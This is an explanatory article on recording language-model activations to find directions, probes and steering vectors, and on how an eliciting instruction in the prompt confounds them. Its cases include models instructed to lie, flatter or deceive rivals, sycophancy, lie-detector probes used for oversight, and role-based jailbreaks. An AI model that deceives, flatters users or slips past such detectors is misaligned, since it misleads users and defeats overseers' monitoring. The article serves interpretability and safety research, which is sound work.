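# Collecting language model activations with and without the eliciting instruction

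## Why do a response's activations reflect the prompt as well as the behaviour?

Researchers study the inside of language models by recording the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The numbers for one piece of text at one stage of the computation form a vector, called an activation. If a model lies in some answers and tells the truth in others, researchers can compare the activations from the two groups and look for a direction, meaning a consistent difference between the vectors that accompanies lying. They use such directions to watch for a behaviour, to strengthen or suppress it, or to study how the model produces it.

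The comparison needs many examples of the behaviour, and a model may produce few without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to make something up but no instruction to do so. A second model judged the responses and gave them a fabrication score of 6.2 out of 100. The score was 92.8 when the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation) told Llama to fabricate. Researchers therefore usually add an eliciting instruction, a line of system or user text that tells the model to lie, and record activations while it answers. Those activations reflect the instruction as well as the lying, so it is hard to tell how much of the resulting direction reflects each.

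For example, a user might paste in a poem and ask whether it is any good. In one run, the system prompt tells the model to flatter the user, and the model answers, "Your poem is a triumph." In another run, the model gets the default prompt, which is the same question with no eliciting instruction, and answers, "Your poem opens well, but the rhymes feel forced." *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses a similar design to find a direction for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One set of system prompts instructed the model to be sycophantic, another set instructed the opposite, and the direction was the difference between the average activations on the two sets of responses.

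### How the instruction reaches a response token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present this vector as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current values and adds the result back:

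$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\left(x_1^{\ell-1},\dots,x_i^{\ell-1}\right) + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}\left(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},\ell}\right)$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},\ell}$ is the sum of the first two terms. The last term is a feed-forward network. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, this network handles each position independently, while attention takes in the current position and all preceding ones. Information from other tokens therefore has to come in through attention. Each attention head, one of several units that work side by side in a layer, contributes a weighted sum,

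$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{ij}$ come out of a softmax, a function whose outputs are all positive and add up to one. So every earlier token gets some weight, even if it is tiny.

Both answers about the poem open with the words "Your poem", and neither has flattered anyone yet. Suppose each word is one token. In the first layer, attention adds a little of the vector for "flatter" in the system prompt to the vector for "poem". It also adds a little from each token of the question and from "Your". The second layer does the same, but the vectors for the question's tokens and "Your" now contain some information from the instruction too, because those tokens come after it. Information from the instruction therefore reaches "poem" both directly and through every token in between, and the number of routes grows with depth.

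It helps to have a notation that keeps the prompt visible. Write

$$h(\ell, t;\, P,\, y_{\le t})$$

for the activation at layer $\ell$ and response token $t$, where $y_{\le t}$ is the response so far and $P$ is the recording prompt, the prompt that stands in the context window when the researcher records. Call the question with the flattery instruction $P_F$ and the question under the default prompt $P_0$. At the second response token the claim is that

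$$h(\ell, 2;\, P_F, \text{Your poem}) \neq h(\ell, 2;\, P_0, \text{Your poem}).$$

Many researchers average over the response and leave the prompt's own tokens out. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), for instance, the average runs over the assistant's response positions and excludes the system prompt and the user's question. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists this response average alongside two alternatives, the average over the prompt tokens and the vector at the last prompt token, and uses the response average. In the notation, the response mean for a response of $T$ tokens is

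$$\bar h(\ell;\, P, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(\ell, t;\, P, y_{\le t}).$$

Dropping the prompt tokens decides which values of $t$ enter the sum. It does nothing to the $P$ inside each term. By the time anyone takes the average, attention has already mixed the instruction into every vector in it. (The reverse does not happen: as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, left-to-right attention makes the state at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so nothing later in the response can alter it.)

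The two vectors are almost guaranteed to differ. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied standard left-to-right models with random starting weights and any finite number of training steps. They proved that, with probability one, two different token sequences produce different vectors at the last token. Later tokens don't affect earlier vectors, so the result also applies at "poem" if we treat it as the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two sequences with the same vector. But the proof doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to shift an average noticeably or regular enough for a simple classifier to detect.

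Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured how much activations change with the wording of a prompt. The system prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit and a rule for dealing with rivals, and the user then introduced himself as an ally or a rival and asked for the bit. Jayabahu wrote the rule in 15 ways and played the same 400 games with each. When the user was an ally, the rule did not apply, but the activation at the point of answering still varied with the rule's wording. Its average distance from the activation under a reference wording was 7.5% of the vector's length at layer 4 and 24% at layer 32. With a rival, the figure at layer 32 was 36%. The wordings differed in both length and meaning, and Jayabahu does not separate the two effects. The activations were also taken at the end of the prompt rather than within a response, though Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026),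 in *PRISM*, among others, have recovered lists of instructions from response tokens alone.

### Directions, probes and steering

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation over examples without the behaviour from the average over examples with it, which is called a difference of means. For the poem, one would average the response means of a hundred flattering answers and subtract the same average for a hundred plain answers.

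Subtraction is supposed to cancel whatever the two groups have in common, such as the topic and the language. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) covers 948 situations in which a user puts social pressure on the model, each under three sycophantic personas and a neutral baseline, with only the system prompt varying. Activations for two personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The figure for one persona in two different situations was nearly the same. The paper attributes the high similarity to the content of the situations, but the closeness of the two figures suggests a large component that all the prompts share. On either explanation, the persona makes a small difference to a large vector, so the paper subtracts the baseline activation for each situation. The persona's system prompt is on only one side of that subtraction,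 so the effect of its text remains in the result along with the sycophancy.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from an activation. For example, a flattery probe would take the activation from an answer about a poem and return the probability that the answer flatters. What that probability means depends on where the labels came from, and they often come from the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts, with 23 pairs organised by type of deception, including seven non-deceptive controls, and 34 by how the prompt frames the request. In the passage that Jayabahu quotes, the probe's task is to predict which of the two prompts was in use.

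The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If a flattery probe has an AUROC of 0.9, a random flattering answer will score higher than a random plain one nine times in ten. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples by the label it is tested on, even if the probe is detecting something else that varies with that label.

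Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates. In the form that Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, use,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A researcher might add the flattery direction while the model answers the poem question under the default prompt, and see whether the verdict on the rhymes gets kinder. With a negative $\alpha$ the same vector should make the model blunter. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applies the method to sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, adding a scaled vector at a single layer near the middle of the model.

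### The prompt that wrote the text and the prompt in the context

In the example, the "with the instruction" condition combines two effects. The instruction changes the words the model writes, and it is in the context while the model computes activations on those words. The first effect comes from the writing prompt, used to generate the response, and the second from the recording prompt, used when collecting the activations.

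The prompt used to write a response is usually also the prompt in place when its activations are recorded, but writing and recording are separate steps even in ordinary practice. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) runs the model over each finished response again and records the activations on that second pass. This technique is called teacher forcing, because the researcher feeds in the tokens instead of letting the model choose them. If the original prompt is still in place, the second pass gives the same activations as the first, apart from rounding, because an activation depends only on the tokens up to that position. But the researcher can change the prompt before the second pass. Recording the flattering answer $y_F$ and the plain answer $y_0$ each with and without the eliciting instruction gives four combinations.

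| | Recording prompt $P_F$ (instruction and question) | Recording prompt $P_0$ (question only) |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing prompt $P_F$** | $\bar h(\ell; P_F, y_F)$: the flattering answer, with the instruction still in the context | $\bar h(\ell; P_0, y_F)$: the flattering answer, replayed as if nobody had asked for flattery |
| **Writing prompt $P_0$** | $\bar h(\ell; P_F, y_0)$: the plain answer, replayed after an instruction that it disobeys | $\bar h(\ell; P_0, y_0)$: the plain answer, as the model gave it |

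In the top left and bottom right cells the text is on-policy, meaning that the model generated it under the prompt now in the context. In the other two cells the text is off-policy, because it is replayed under a prompt that might never have led the model to produce it. The obvious flattery direction, top left minus bottom right, reflects a change in both the words and the context. The two off-policy cells let us split that difference into a part due to the words and a part due to the context.

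In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. For comparison, they collected 1,200 more responses to the same questions, some with one of four neutral system prompts and some with none. Their direction is the average activation for these default responses minus the average for the roles. In *Behavioral Couplings*, both sides of the subtraction come from the top left cell, because the negative examples also have an instruction, such as one to prefer eagles where the positive prompt asks for owls. This cancels the effect of having an instruction, but not the effect of its content.

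Both sides of the comparison can also come from the bottom right cell, if the model sometimes flatters without being asked. Luikham's uninstructed scenarios work this way, and a judge model then sorts the answers into honest and deceptive. Nobody told the model to deceive in either group, but the scenarios may still differ between the groups.

The table assumes that the model under study wrote the text, but this isn't always the case. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes its sycophancy direction from ready-made pairs of examples that differ only in their last token. Any prompt before that token is the same in both examples, so the contrast removes it. This makes the contrast very clean, but it reduces the behaviour to a single token that the model did not choose. The activations can also come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. Lu and colleagues ran responses written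 by the chat-trained version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version, which has had no such training, and found nearly identical main axes of variation among the roles.

### Why the purpose matters

How much it matters that a direction partly reflects the prompt depends on what the direction is used for. A flattery detector, for example, has to work on a model that flatters without being told to, because instructed flattery is already known about. A probe that had learned only to recognise a request for flattery would do very well on test examples made the same way as its training examples, but would fail in use, where there is no such request. Results that pool instructed and uninstructed behaviour can hide this problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its lie detector has an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct,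 over a mixture of instructed and unprompted deception. When the two kinds are scored separately, there is a gap that the paper calls large and consistent. The missing instruction may not explain the whole gap. In one of the paper's cases, the unprompted answer labelled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful answer, so it seems reasonable that the detector scored them within 0.01 of each other.

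For steering, some instruction in the vector may do no harm and could even help. The test is whether the vector changes the behaviour and what else it changes. Ye and colleagues, whose targets included a flattering style, compared sources of steering vectors across three models. Vectors taken at the last token of prompts that contained the instruction but no answer had an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for vectors averaged over answers that showed the behaviour, with no prompt in front of them. Someone who only wants a working vector therefore has little reason to remove the instruction, unless it causes side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, may be partly entangled with refusal. In its runs the entanglement mostly made the models safer, but sycophancy on Llama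 was an exception, and each point in the study is a single run.

Claims about mechanism are the hardest to defend, because the instruction is a rival explanation. Suppose a paper concludes that a model represents flattery along some direction. A good probe score does not establish that the model uses that direction. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model to deceive rivals in the secret-bit game and fitted a probe that recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, yet adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. Successful steering is better evidence of use, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Adding a direction that represented only "the prompt asks for flattery" would presumably also make the model flatter, since these models follow instructions. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases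 where one occurs without the other, such as a model that ignores a request to flatter or one that flatters without being asked.

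## How are activations collected while the instruction is present?

The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which used it to find directions for character traits. The model answers the same questions under two sets of system prompts, written to elicit opposite behaviours. A second model, the judge, discards answers that don't follow their prompt. The direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. The eliciting instruction stays in the context throughout, so the answers are generated and the activations recorded under the same prompt.

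### The recipe in full

*Behavioral Couplings* uses this recipe to study whether two behaviours can become linked in a model, so that bringing out one also brings out the other. The team trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, one of whom loves both owls and acacia trees. To get a direction for loving owls, the team then went through these steps:

1. Write five system prompts that ask for the behaviour and five that ask for a contrasting one, such as a preference for eagles, or for a refusal.
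2. Put the same 20 questions under all ten prompts. These questions play no part in the later tests.
3. Sample five answers to each pairing of a prompt and a question, with at most 256 tokens per answer. Each group then has 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 candidates.
4. Have a judge model remove the answers that don't follow their system prompt.
5. Take the response mean of each remaining answer at every layer.
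6. Average the response means within each group, and subtract the negative group's average from the positive group's.

As a formula, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{(P,y)\in D^+} \bar h(\ell; P, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{(P,y)\in D^-} \bar h(\ell; P, y),$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ contain the answers that survive the judge, each with the prompt that produced it. A long answer counts no more than a short one, because each enters the sum as a single average. When the team added the owl vector while the model answered with an empty system prompt, all ten test answers expressed a preference for owls at the best layer and strength.

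Other papers follow the same steps with different numbers of prompts, questions and answers. *Neural Transparency* uses five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, all written by Claude Haiku 3.5, and takes one answer for each combination of prompt and question, 400 in all. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses eight instructions on each side and 15 questions, and keeps about 200 answers per condition.

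### What each step cancels

It helps to treat the response mean as a sum of parts. This is a simplification, since the layers mix their inputs in more complicated ways, but it shows what subtraction can and can't do. For question $i$ under wording $k$ of the positive instruction, write

$$\bar h \approx q_i + c + m_+ + w_k + b_+.$$

Here $q_i$ is the effect of the question's topic, $c$ is the effect of having any such instruction at all, $m_+$ is the effect of what the instruction means, and $w_k$ is the effect of its particular wording. The last term, $b_+$, is what the words of the answer contribute, including both the behaviour and the style. The negative group has the same $q_i$ and $c$ but its own versions of the rest. Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves

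$$v \approx (m_+ - m_-) + (b_+ - b_-) + (\bar w_+ - \bar w_-).$$

Comparing the two groups cancels out the effect of topic, because each question appears 25 times in each group, at least before the judge removes anything. It also cancels out the effect of having an instruction, because both groups have one.

Averaging activations over several wordings of the instruction reduces the effects specific to each wording but doesn't eliminate them. If these effects are independent and similar in size, averaging over five wordings reduces them to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of what they would be with one. Sampling more answers under the same prompts doesn't reduce them further, because five hundred answers written under five prompts still reflect only five wordings.

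Small changes in an instruction's wording can have a large effect. In a separate experiment, *Behavioral Couplings* used three nearly synonymous instructions to tell the model that it loved owls, and the model also named the acacia as its favourite tree in 73%, 45% and 51% of answers. Another character studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. The model expressed the wish for conquest in 62% of answers when told that it was "deeply fascinated" by quantum mechanics and quantum computing, but in 21% when told that they were its "strongest interest". With 100 answers per wording, the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, though the experiment measured behaviour, not activations.

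Using a single wording can also make directions look more alike than they are. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared how much persona, style and topic directions overlap across four domains. It first used the same pair of style prompts, formal and casual, in every domain, and the style directions came out nearly identical because the same contrast had produced them all. With 12 different style pairs, the style directions still overlapped with one another more than the persona directions did, so the single pair had exaggerated a real pattern.

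Who writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) used different language models to write the opposed prompts and found that the resulting vectors still steered LLaMA-3-8B well, even when a small open model wrote them. However, all of the models wrote prompts for the same traits, so the test varied the wording but not the meaning.

Using the judge to remove answers that don't follow their instruction brings the part of the vector due to the behaviour up to its full size. Suppose 80% of the answers written under a flattery instruction flatter, and so do 10% of those written under the opposing instruction. Without the filter, the part of the vector due to flattery is only 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of its full size, while the part due to the instruction is not reduced.

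### What survives the subtraction

The meaning of the instruction survives everything above. All five positive prompts ask for owls, so averaging them leaves the request for owls intact. This affects how to read the steering results in *Behavioral Couplings*. Adding the owl vector made the model name the acacia in up to 60% of answers, which the paper takes as a sign that the two preferences are linked. But simply instructing the model to love owls had the same effect in 56% of answers on average. A vector made up mostly of the instruction would therefore explain the steering result about as well as one made up mostly of the preference. (The comparison is loose, because the 60% is the best result over many layers and strengths, with ten answers at each.)

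Differences in style also remain in the vector, because the prompts often specify a style. The humour prompts in *Steering at the Source* (2026) instruct the model to use jokes, puns and "playful language". The prompts it labels neutral instruct the model to be serious and avoid jokes, or to focus on "clear, factual information". The resulting vector points from deliberate seriousness to deliberate humour, and it includes whatever distinguishes playful prose from factual prose. That may be acceptable for humour, since a playful style is part of being funny. It would be a bigger problem for lying if the prompts also made the model sound more confident when it lied.

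Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured how much of a vector's effect comes from such extras. They gave four open models two games of chance, including a card game in which every extra card brings points but raises the risk of a large loss. One pair of prompts told the model to flip either as many cards as possible or very few, and vectors made from instructions like these changed how the models played. They then built 12 directions for surface features, such as large quantities and the format of the answer, and removed those directions from the vectors. Only 32% of the effect on play remained (95% interval 18% to 47%). Most of the drop came from removing the quantity cues, so the vectors had largely been pushing the models towards big numbers.

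This evidence needs some care because the activations came from the end of the prompt, not from a response, and because choosing big numbers is arguably part of taking risks in a game about how many cards to flip. Still, vectors the team made from the models' own choices, without contrasting any instructions, kept 74% of their effect after the same treatment.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tried the persona recipe, averaging activations over answers that the models wrote as someone "risk-seeking and bold" or "cautious and risk-averse". The resulting vector did not clearly change how any of the four models played. Vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people, however, usually changed how the models rated themselves on questionnaires. Asking a model to be bold in conversation seems to mostly produce a direction for talking like a bold person.

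### Separating a role from its subject matter

Some instructions, such as "answer as a lawyer", have no obvious opposite. A lawyer prompt is also likely to come with legal questions, so the direction might represent law in general. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, addressed this by asking every role the same 90 questions. They used six occupations, including a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier, and took 15 questions from each role's domain, so the cashier also answered questions about corporate law.

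For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation under a default prompt from the activation under the role prompt. They then averaged the in-domain and out-of-domain results separately and gave each average half the weight:

$$v_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v_r^{\text{in}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v_r^{\text{out}}.$$

A plain average over all 90 questions would have given 83% of the weight to the out-of-domain ones.

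Comparing the in-domain and out-of-domain halves shows whether the vector depends on subject matter. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two vectors for the same role had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, against 0.37 for different roles. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. The vector from one half nearly always identified the same role in the other half. The main exception was the cashier on Llama, where the out-of-domain vectors matched the right role in as few as 10% of runs at one sampling temperature.

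Crossing roles with question topics separates the role from the topic, but not from the role's prompt, which was in the context for all 90 answers. At most 35% of the out-of-domain answers in any test condition were fully and coherently in role, yet the vectors still pointed to the right role. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents the role even when it expresses it only subtly, but text from the role prompt leaking into the response tokens would produce the same pattern. The evidence of stability doesn't rule this out either. Thirty repeated extractions of each vector agreed closely, but all of them used the same role prompt, so a vector that mainly represented the prompt would be at least as stable.

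Using a default prompt on the other side of the comparison doesn't cancel the effect of having any role instruction at all, and the study also gives an idea of how large that effect can be. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length, depending on the role and the model, lay along a direction common to all six roles. When the researchers steered Qwen with the whole vector, the share of answers fully in role rose by 22.8 percentage points. The role-specific part alone raised it by 16.9 points. The common part, despite its size, raised it by only 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for a random vector.

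It is unclear what the common part represents, or whether it is related to the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues. On Qwen, the role prompts replace the line in the default prompt that gives the model's name and maker, so the common part may partly represent the absence of that line. Opposed role prompts would cancel this difference, since neither would include the line. The researchers deliberately canceled another such difference by ending every prompt, including the default one, with the same sentence about the format of the answer.

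### Selection by the judge

The judge removes disobedient answers, such as a blunt verdict after a request for flattery, but these are the most useful ones for telling the behaviour apart from the instruction. Without them, every flattering answer follows an instruction to flatter and every plain answer follows the opposite instruction. Regression on that data cannot separate how much of the difference in activations comes from the behaviour and how much from the instruction, because the two always vary together.

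Filtering can also reintroduce topic differences between the two groups. Suppose one of the 20 questions is about a medical symptom, and the model refuses to flatter the user when answering it. All 25 answers on the positive side fail, while the 25 on the negative side pass. The medical question now makes up 5% of the negative group and none of the positive group, so the vector partly points away from medicine. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues prevent this by subtracting within each question before averaging across questions. But a question with no surviving answers on one side still drops out, so the vector represents only the questions on which the model followed the instruction.

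The threshold for keeping an answer also matters, because a strict one favours blatant examples, and a flattery vector made from gushing praise may be a poor guide to mild flattery. *Persona Matters* keeps answers that the judge scores at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same cut-off, so that the directions reflect "consistent persona expression rather than noise". Sampedro Mazon and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 3, keep the 2s and 3s, and weight them by score, so a 3 counts one and a half times as much as a 2. They had first planned to keep only the 3s. At the highest sampling temperature, no role on Llama then reached the required ten answers in any of 30 runs, so the study left that setting out.

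Judges may also respond to features they were not asked to score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests language-model judges for 12 kinds of bias, including length, assertiveness and sentiment. If a judge gives assertive answers a higher flattery score, the answers kept after filtering will be more assertive than the model's usual flattery, and the vector will partly represent assertiveness.

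A judge can filter very broadly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) studies how traits can pass between models through apparently unrelated data. In that study, a judge had to remove references to lions from lists of names, and it removed every "Alison" and "Lyle" as well as every "Lionel" and "Leo". The persona recipe uses a judge to keep answers that show a trait, not to delete them, so a judge that relied on surface resemblance would favour answers that repeat the instruction's vocabulary.

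Some answers repeat the instruction. In Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, about a quarter of Llama's answers under the role prompts stated the role outright, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". When the researchers rebuilt the vectors without these answers, the lawyer's and the athlete's moved the most, and the lowest cosine similarity between a rebuilt vector and its original was 0.945. The effect was modest, since all the vectors remained identifiable, but it shows that text restating the instruction can pass the filter and shift the result.

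People usually check only a small sample of the judge's scores. In the same study, one author compared pairs of answers that the judge had scored 3 and 2, and agreed with its ranking in 38 of 49 clear cases. The filter keeps answers with either score, so such disagreements would change the answers' weights but not which answers are included.

### Fitting a classifier to the two groups

A probe can replace the subtraction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty probe from 50 scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and on Qwen3.6-27B. In each scenario, the system prompt tells the model that it made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about the mistake. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ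 only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes its own answer under each version, so both texts are on-policy.

This is a tighter control than five loosely matched prompts on each side, because the role, the mistake and the model's knowledge of the mistake appear on both sides and cancel. Only the closing instruction differs within every pair, so its effect does not cancel.

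The researchers took the response mean of each answer and fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{honest} \mid \bar h) = \sigma(w^{\top}\bar h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $w$, scaled to length one, give the direction, and $b$ fixes the boundary between the two groups. Herbster and colleagues use the boundary during steering, so that they change only the tokens that fall on the dishonest side.

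The classifier's direction is often close to the difference of means. For compassion, which the team also studied, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen. For honesty it was 0.94 on Llama but only 0.80 on Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. The difference of means includes every average difference between the groups, in proportion to its size, while a classifier gives more weight to differences that are consistent across examples. That could make the problem with the instruction worse, because the honest answers vary with the scenario while the content of the closing instruction stays the same. The similarity figures don't show whether this happened on Qwen.

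The honesty direction did work when nobody had told the model to lie. In the game Among Us, some players are secret impostors who win by deceiving the rest. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with one of the team's methods and to 80% with another. The direction is useful beyond the prompts that produced it, but, as with flattery, successful steering doesn't show what the direction represents.

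The method worked less well on ordinary text. On Llama, activations from benchmark questions unrelated to deception fell near the honesty boundary or on its dishonest side. One of the steering methods then altered many of those tokens, and the model's benchmark performance got worse. The classifier was trained only on answers given under an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deflect, so its training data didn't determine where an answer with neither instruction would fall.

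## How are activations collected under a default prompt?

Herbster and colleagues trained their honesty classifier only on instructed answers, and it performed poorly on ordinary text. Recording activations under a default prompt supplies the missing uninstructed examples, and researchers do it in three ways. They use default answers as a baseline for instructed ones, sort default answers by what the model did, or train the behaviour into the model's weights and compare the trained model with the original. Only the last two methods remove the instruction from the examples that show the behaviour.

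### Default answers as the baseline

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis to find where a chat model's usual character, the helpful assistant, sits among all the characters it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4 helped them list 275 roles and write five system prompts for each. They asked the same 240 questions under all five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Questions such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" leave room for character to show. For the default condition, they asked each question under four system prompts to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

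A judge model sorted the role responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) and none. The team computed response means for every role with at least ten responses in one of the first two classes. The Assistant Axis uses only full role-play. At each layer it is

$$a^{\ell} = \bar h^{\ell}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h^{\ell}_{r},$$

where $\bar h^{\ell}_{r}$ is the average over the fully role-played responses for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles that had enough of them.

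Both sides use the same questions, so the effect of the questions largely cancels. But only one side has a role instruction in its context. Averaging over 275 roles shrinks the effects specific to each role prompt to about 6% of their original size, if those effects are independent and similar in size. It doesn't shrink the effect all the role prompts share, which comes from telling the model to be someone. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also subtracted a default prompt from role prompts, and found that a large share of every role vector was common to all their six roles.

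A separate calculation gives some idea of how much this matters. Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors to find the directions along which the vectors vary most. Every response behind those vectors had a role instruction in the context, so the presence of an instruction can't explain the differences between them. The first component had characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. They then placed the default average on this component, and it fell near the consultants' end, about 3% of the way along the range.

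The cosine similarity between this component and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Squaring 0.71 gives 0.50, so at least half of the axis's squared length lies along a direction that the presence of a role instruction didn't create. The rest could include the effect of having a role instruction. The component is still affected by what the instructions say, since a ghost's prompt and a consultant's prompt have different contents.

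Researchers can't always use the first component instead of the subtraction. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default average was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the subtraction, which works for any model. But the subtraction puts the default at one end by construction, so researchers can't use it to show that the default is an extreme case.

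The axis seems to track more than the presence of a role prompt. The team had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and gave the model under study no system prompt. The model's activations stayed near the default end in conversations about coding, but moved towards the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, although nobody had assigned it a role.

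Steering models away from the default end of the axis also made them more willing to claim another identity. Limiting how far activations could move in that direction cut harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training by giving it a character) by nearly 60%, with no loss on the benchmarks. This result is weaker evidence about what the axis represents, because these jailbreaks work through a role instruction. Suppressing a direction that represented only "the prompt assigns a role" would presumably weaken them too.

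In the rerun in which the base version of Gemma read the chat-trained model's responses, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. Vectors for the same role agreed more closely, at above 0.99, but the components are the stricter comparison because role vectors are plain averages that contain everything the responses have in common. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model probably acquires these axes before chat training. The result also means that much of the structure is available to a model that reads the text without having generated it.

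### A default prompt is still a prompt

A default prompt omits the eliciting instruction but still contains other text. Chat models receive each message inside a template, a fixed frame of extra tokens, and some templates add text the researcher didn't write. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that Qwen3's template inserts an empty thinking block before the answer when visible reasoning is switched off, and the study counts response tokens only from the end of that block. Other templates supply a system prompt when the researcher leaves it blank, such as Qwen's line giving the model's name and maker.

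"No system prompt" and "a neutral system prompt" are therefore different conditions. In Lu and colleagues' default set, 960 of the 1,200 responses had a system prompt that instructed the model to behave normally, and 240 had none. Comparing the two groups would be an easy way to measure how far a neutral prompt moves the activations.

The user's latest message largely predicts where the next response falls along the Assistant Axis, though a message also reflects the conversation before it. Lu and colleagues took about 15,000 user messages per model from the conversations without a system prompt and turned each into a vector that summarises its meaning. A regression on those vectors explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that response had moved from the previous one.

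Some of the messages that moved the model furthest from its default asked for writing in a particular voice, which is effectively an instruction even outside the system prompt. The poem example has the same problem, since "I spent ten years on this, please tell me it's good" is as plain a request for flattery as any system prompt. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) offers the useful rule that test prompts should give a behaviour an occasion to appear without naming it. Under this rule, a prompt could present a weak poem from a proud author but could not include a plea for praise.

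### Sorting default answers by outcome

If a model sometimes shows the behaviour unasked, researchers can give it only default prompts and form the two groups according to its answers. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this with 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values developers train into models, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered each request once, and a panel of five other models labelled the answers. Llama answered 42 requests with a clarifying question instead of doing the task, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail, and complied with nearly all of the other 58.

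Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before Llama generated any text, and trained a probe to predict whether a derail would follow. On held-out requests, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gets 0.5.

No instruction to ask questions can explain this, because there wasn't one. But each request appears in only one of the two groups, and the requests that led to derails may differ from the others. In the rough sum of parts used for the instructed recipe, the difference of means is now

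$$v \approx (\bar q_+ - \bar q_-) + (b_+ - b_-),$$

where $\bar q_+$ and $\bar q_-$ are the average effects of the questions in each group and $b_+$ and $b_-$ are the effects of the behaviour. The terms for the instruction have gone, and the terms for the questions, which used to cancel, have come back. At the last prompt token there is no answer yet, so the behaviour terms can only be the model's inclination to answer one way or the other.

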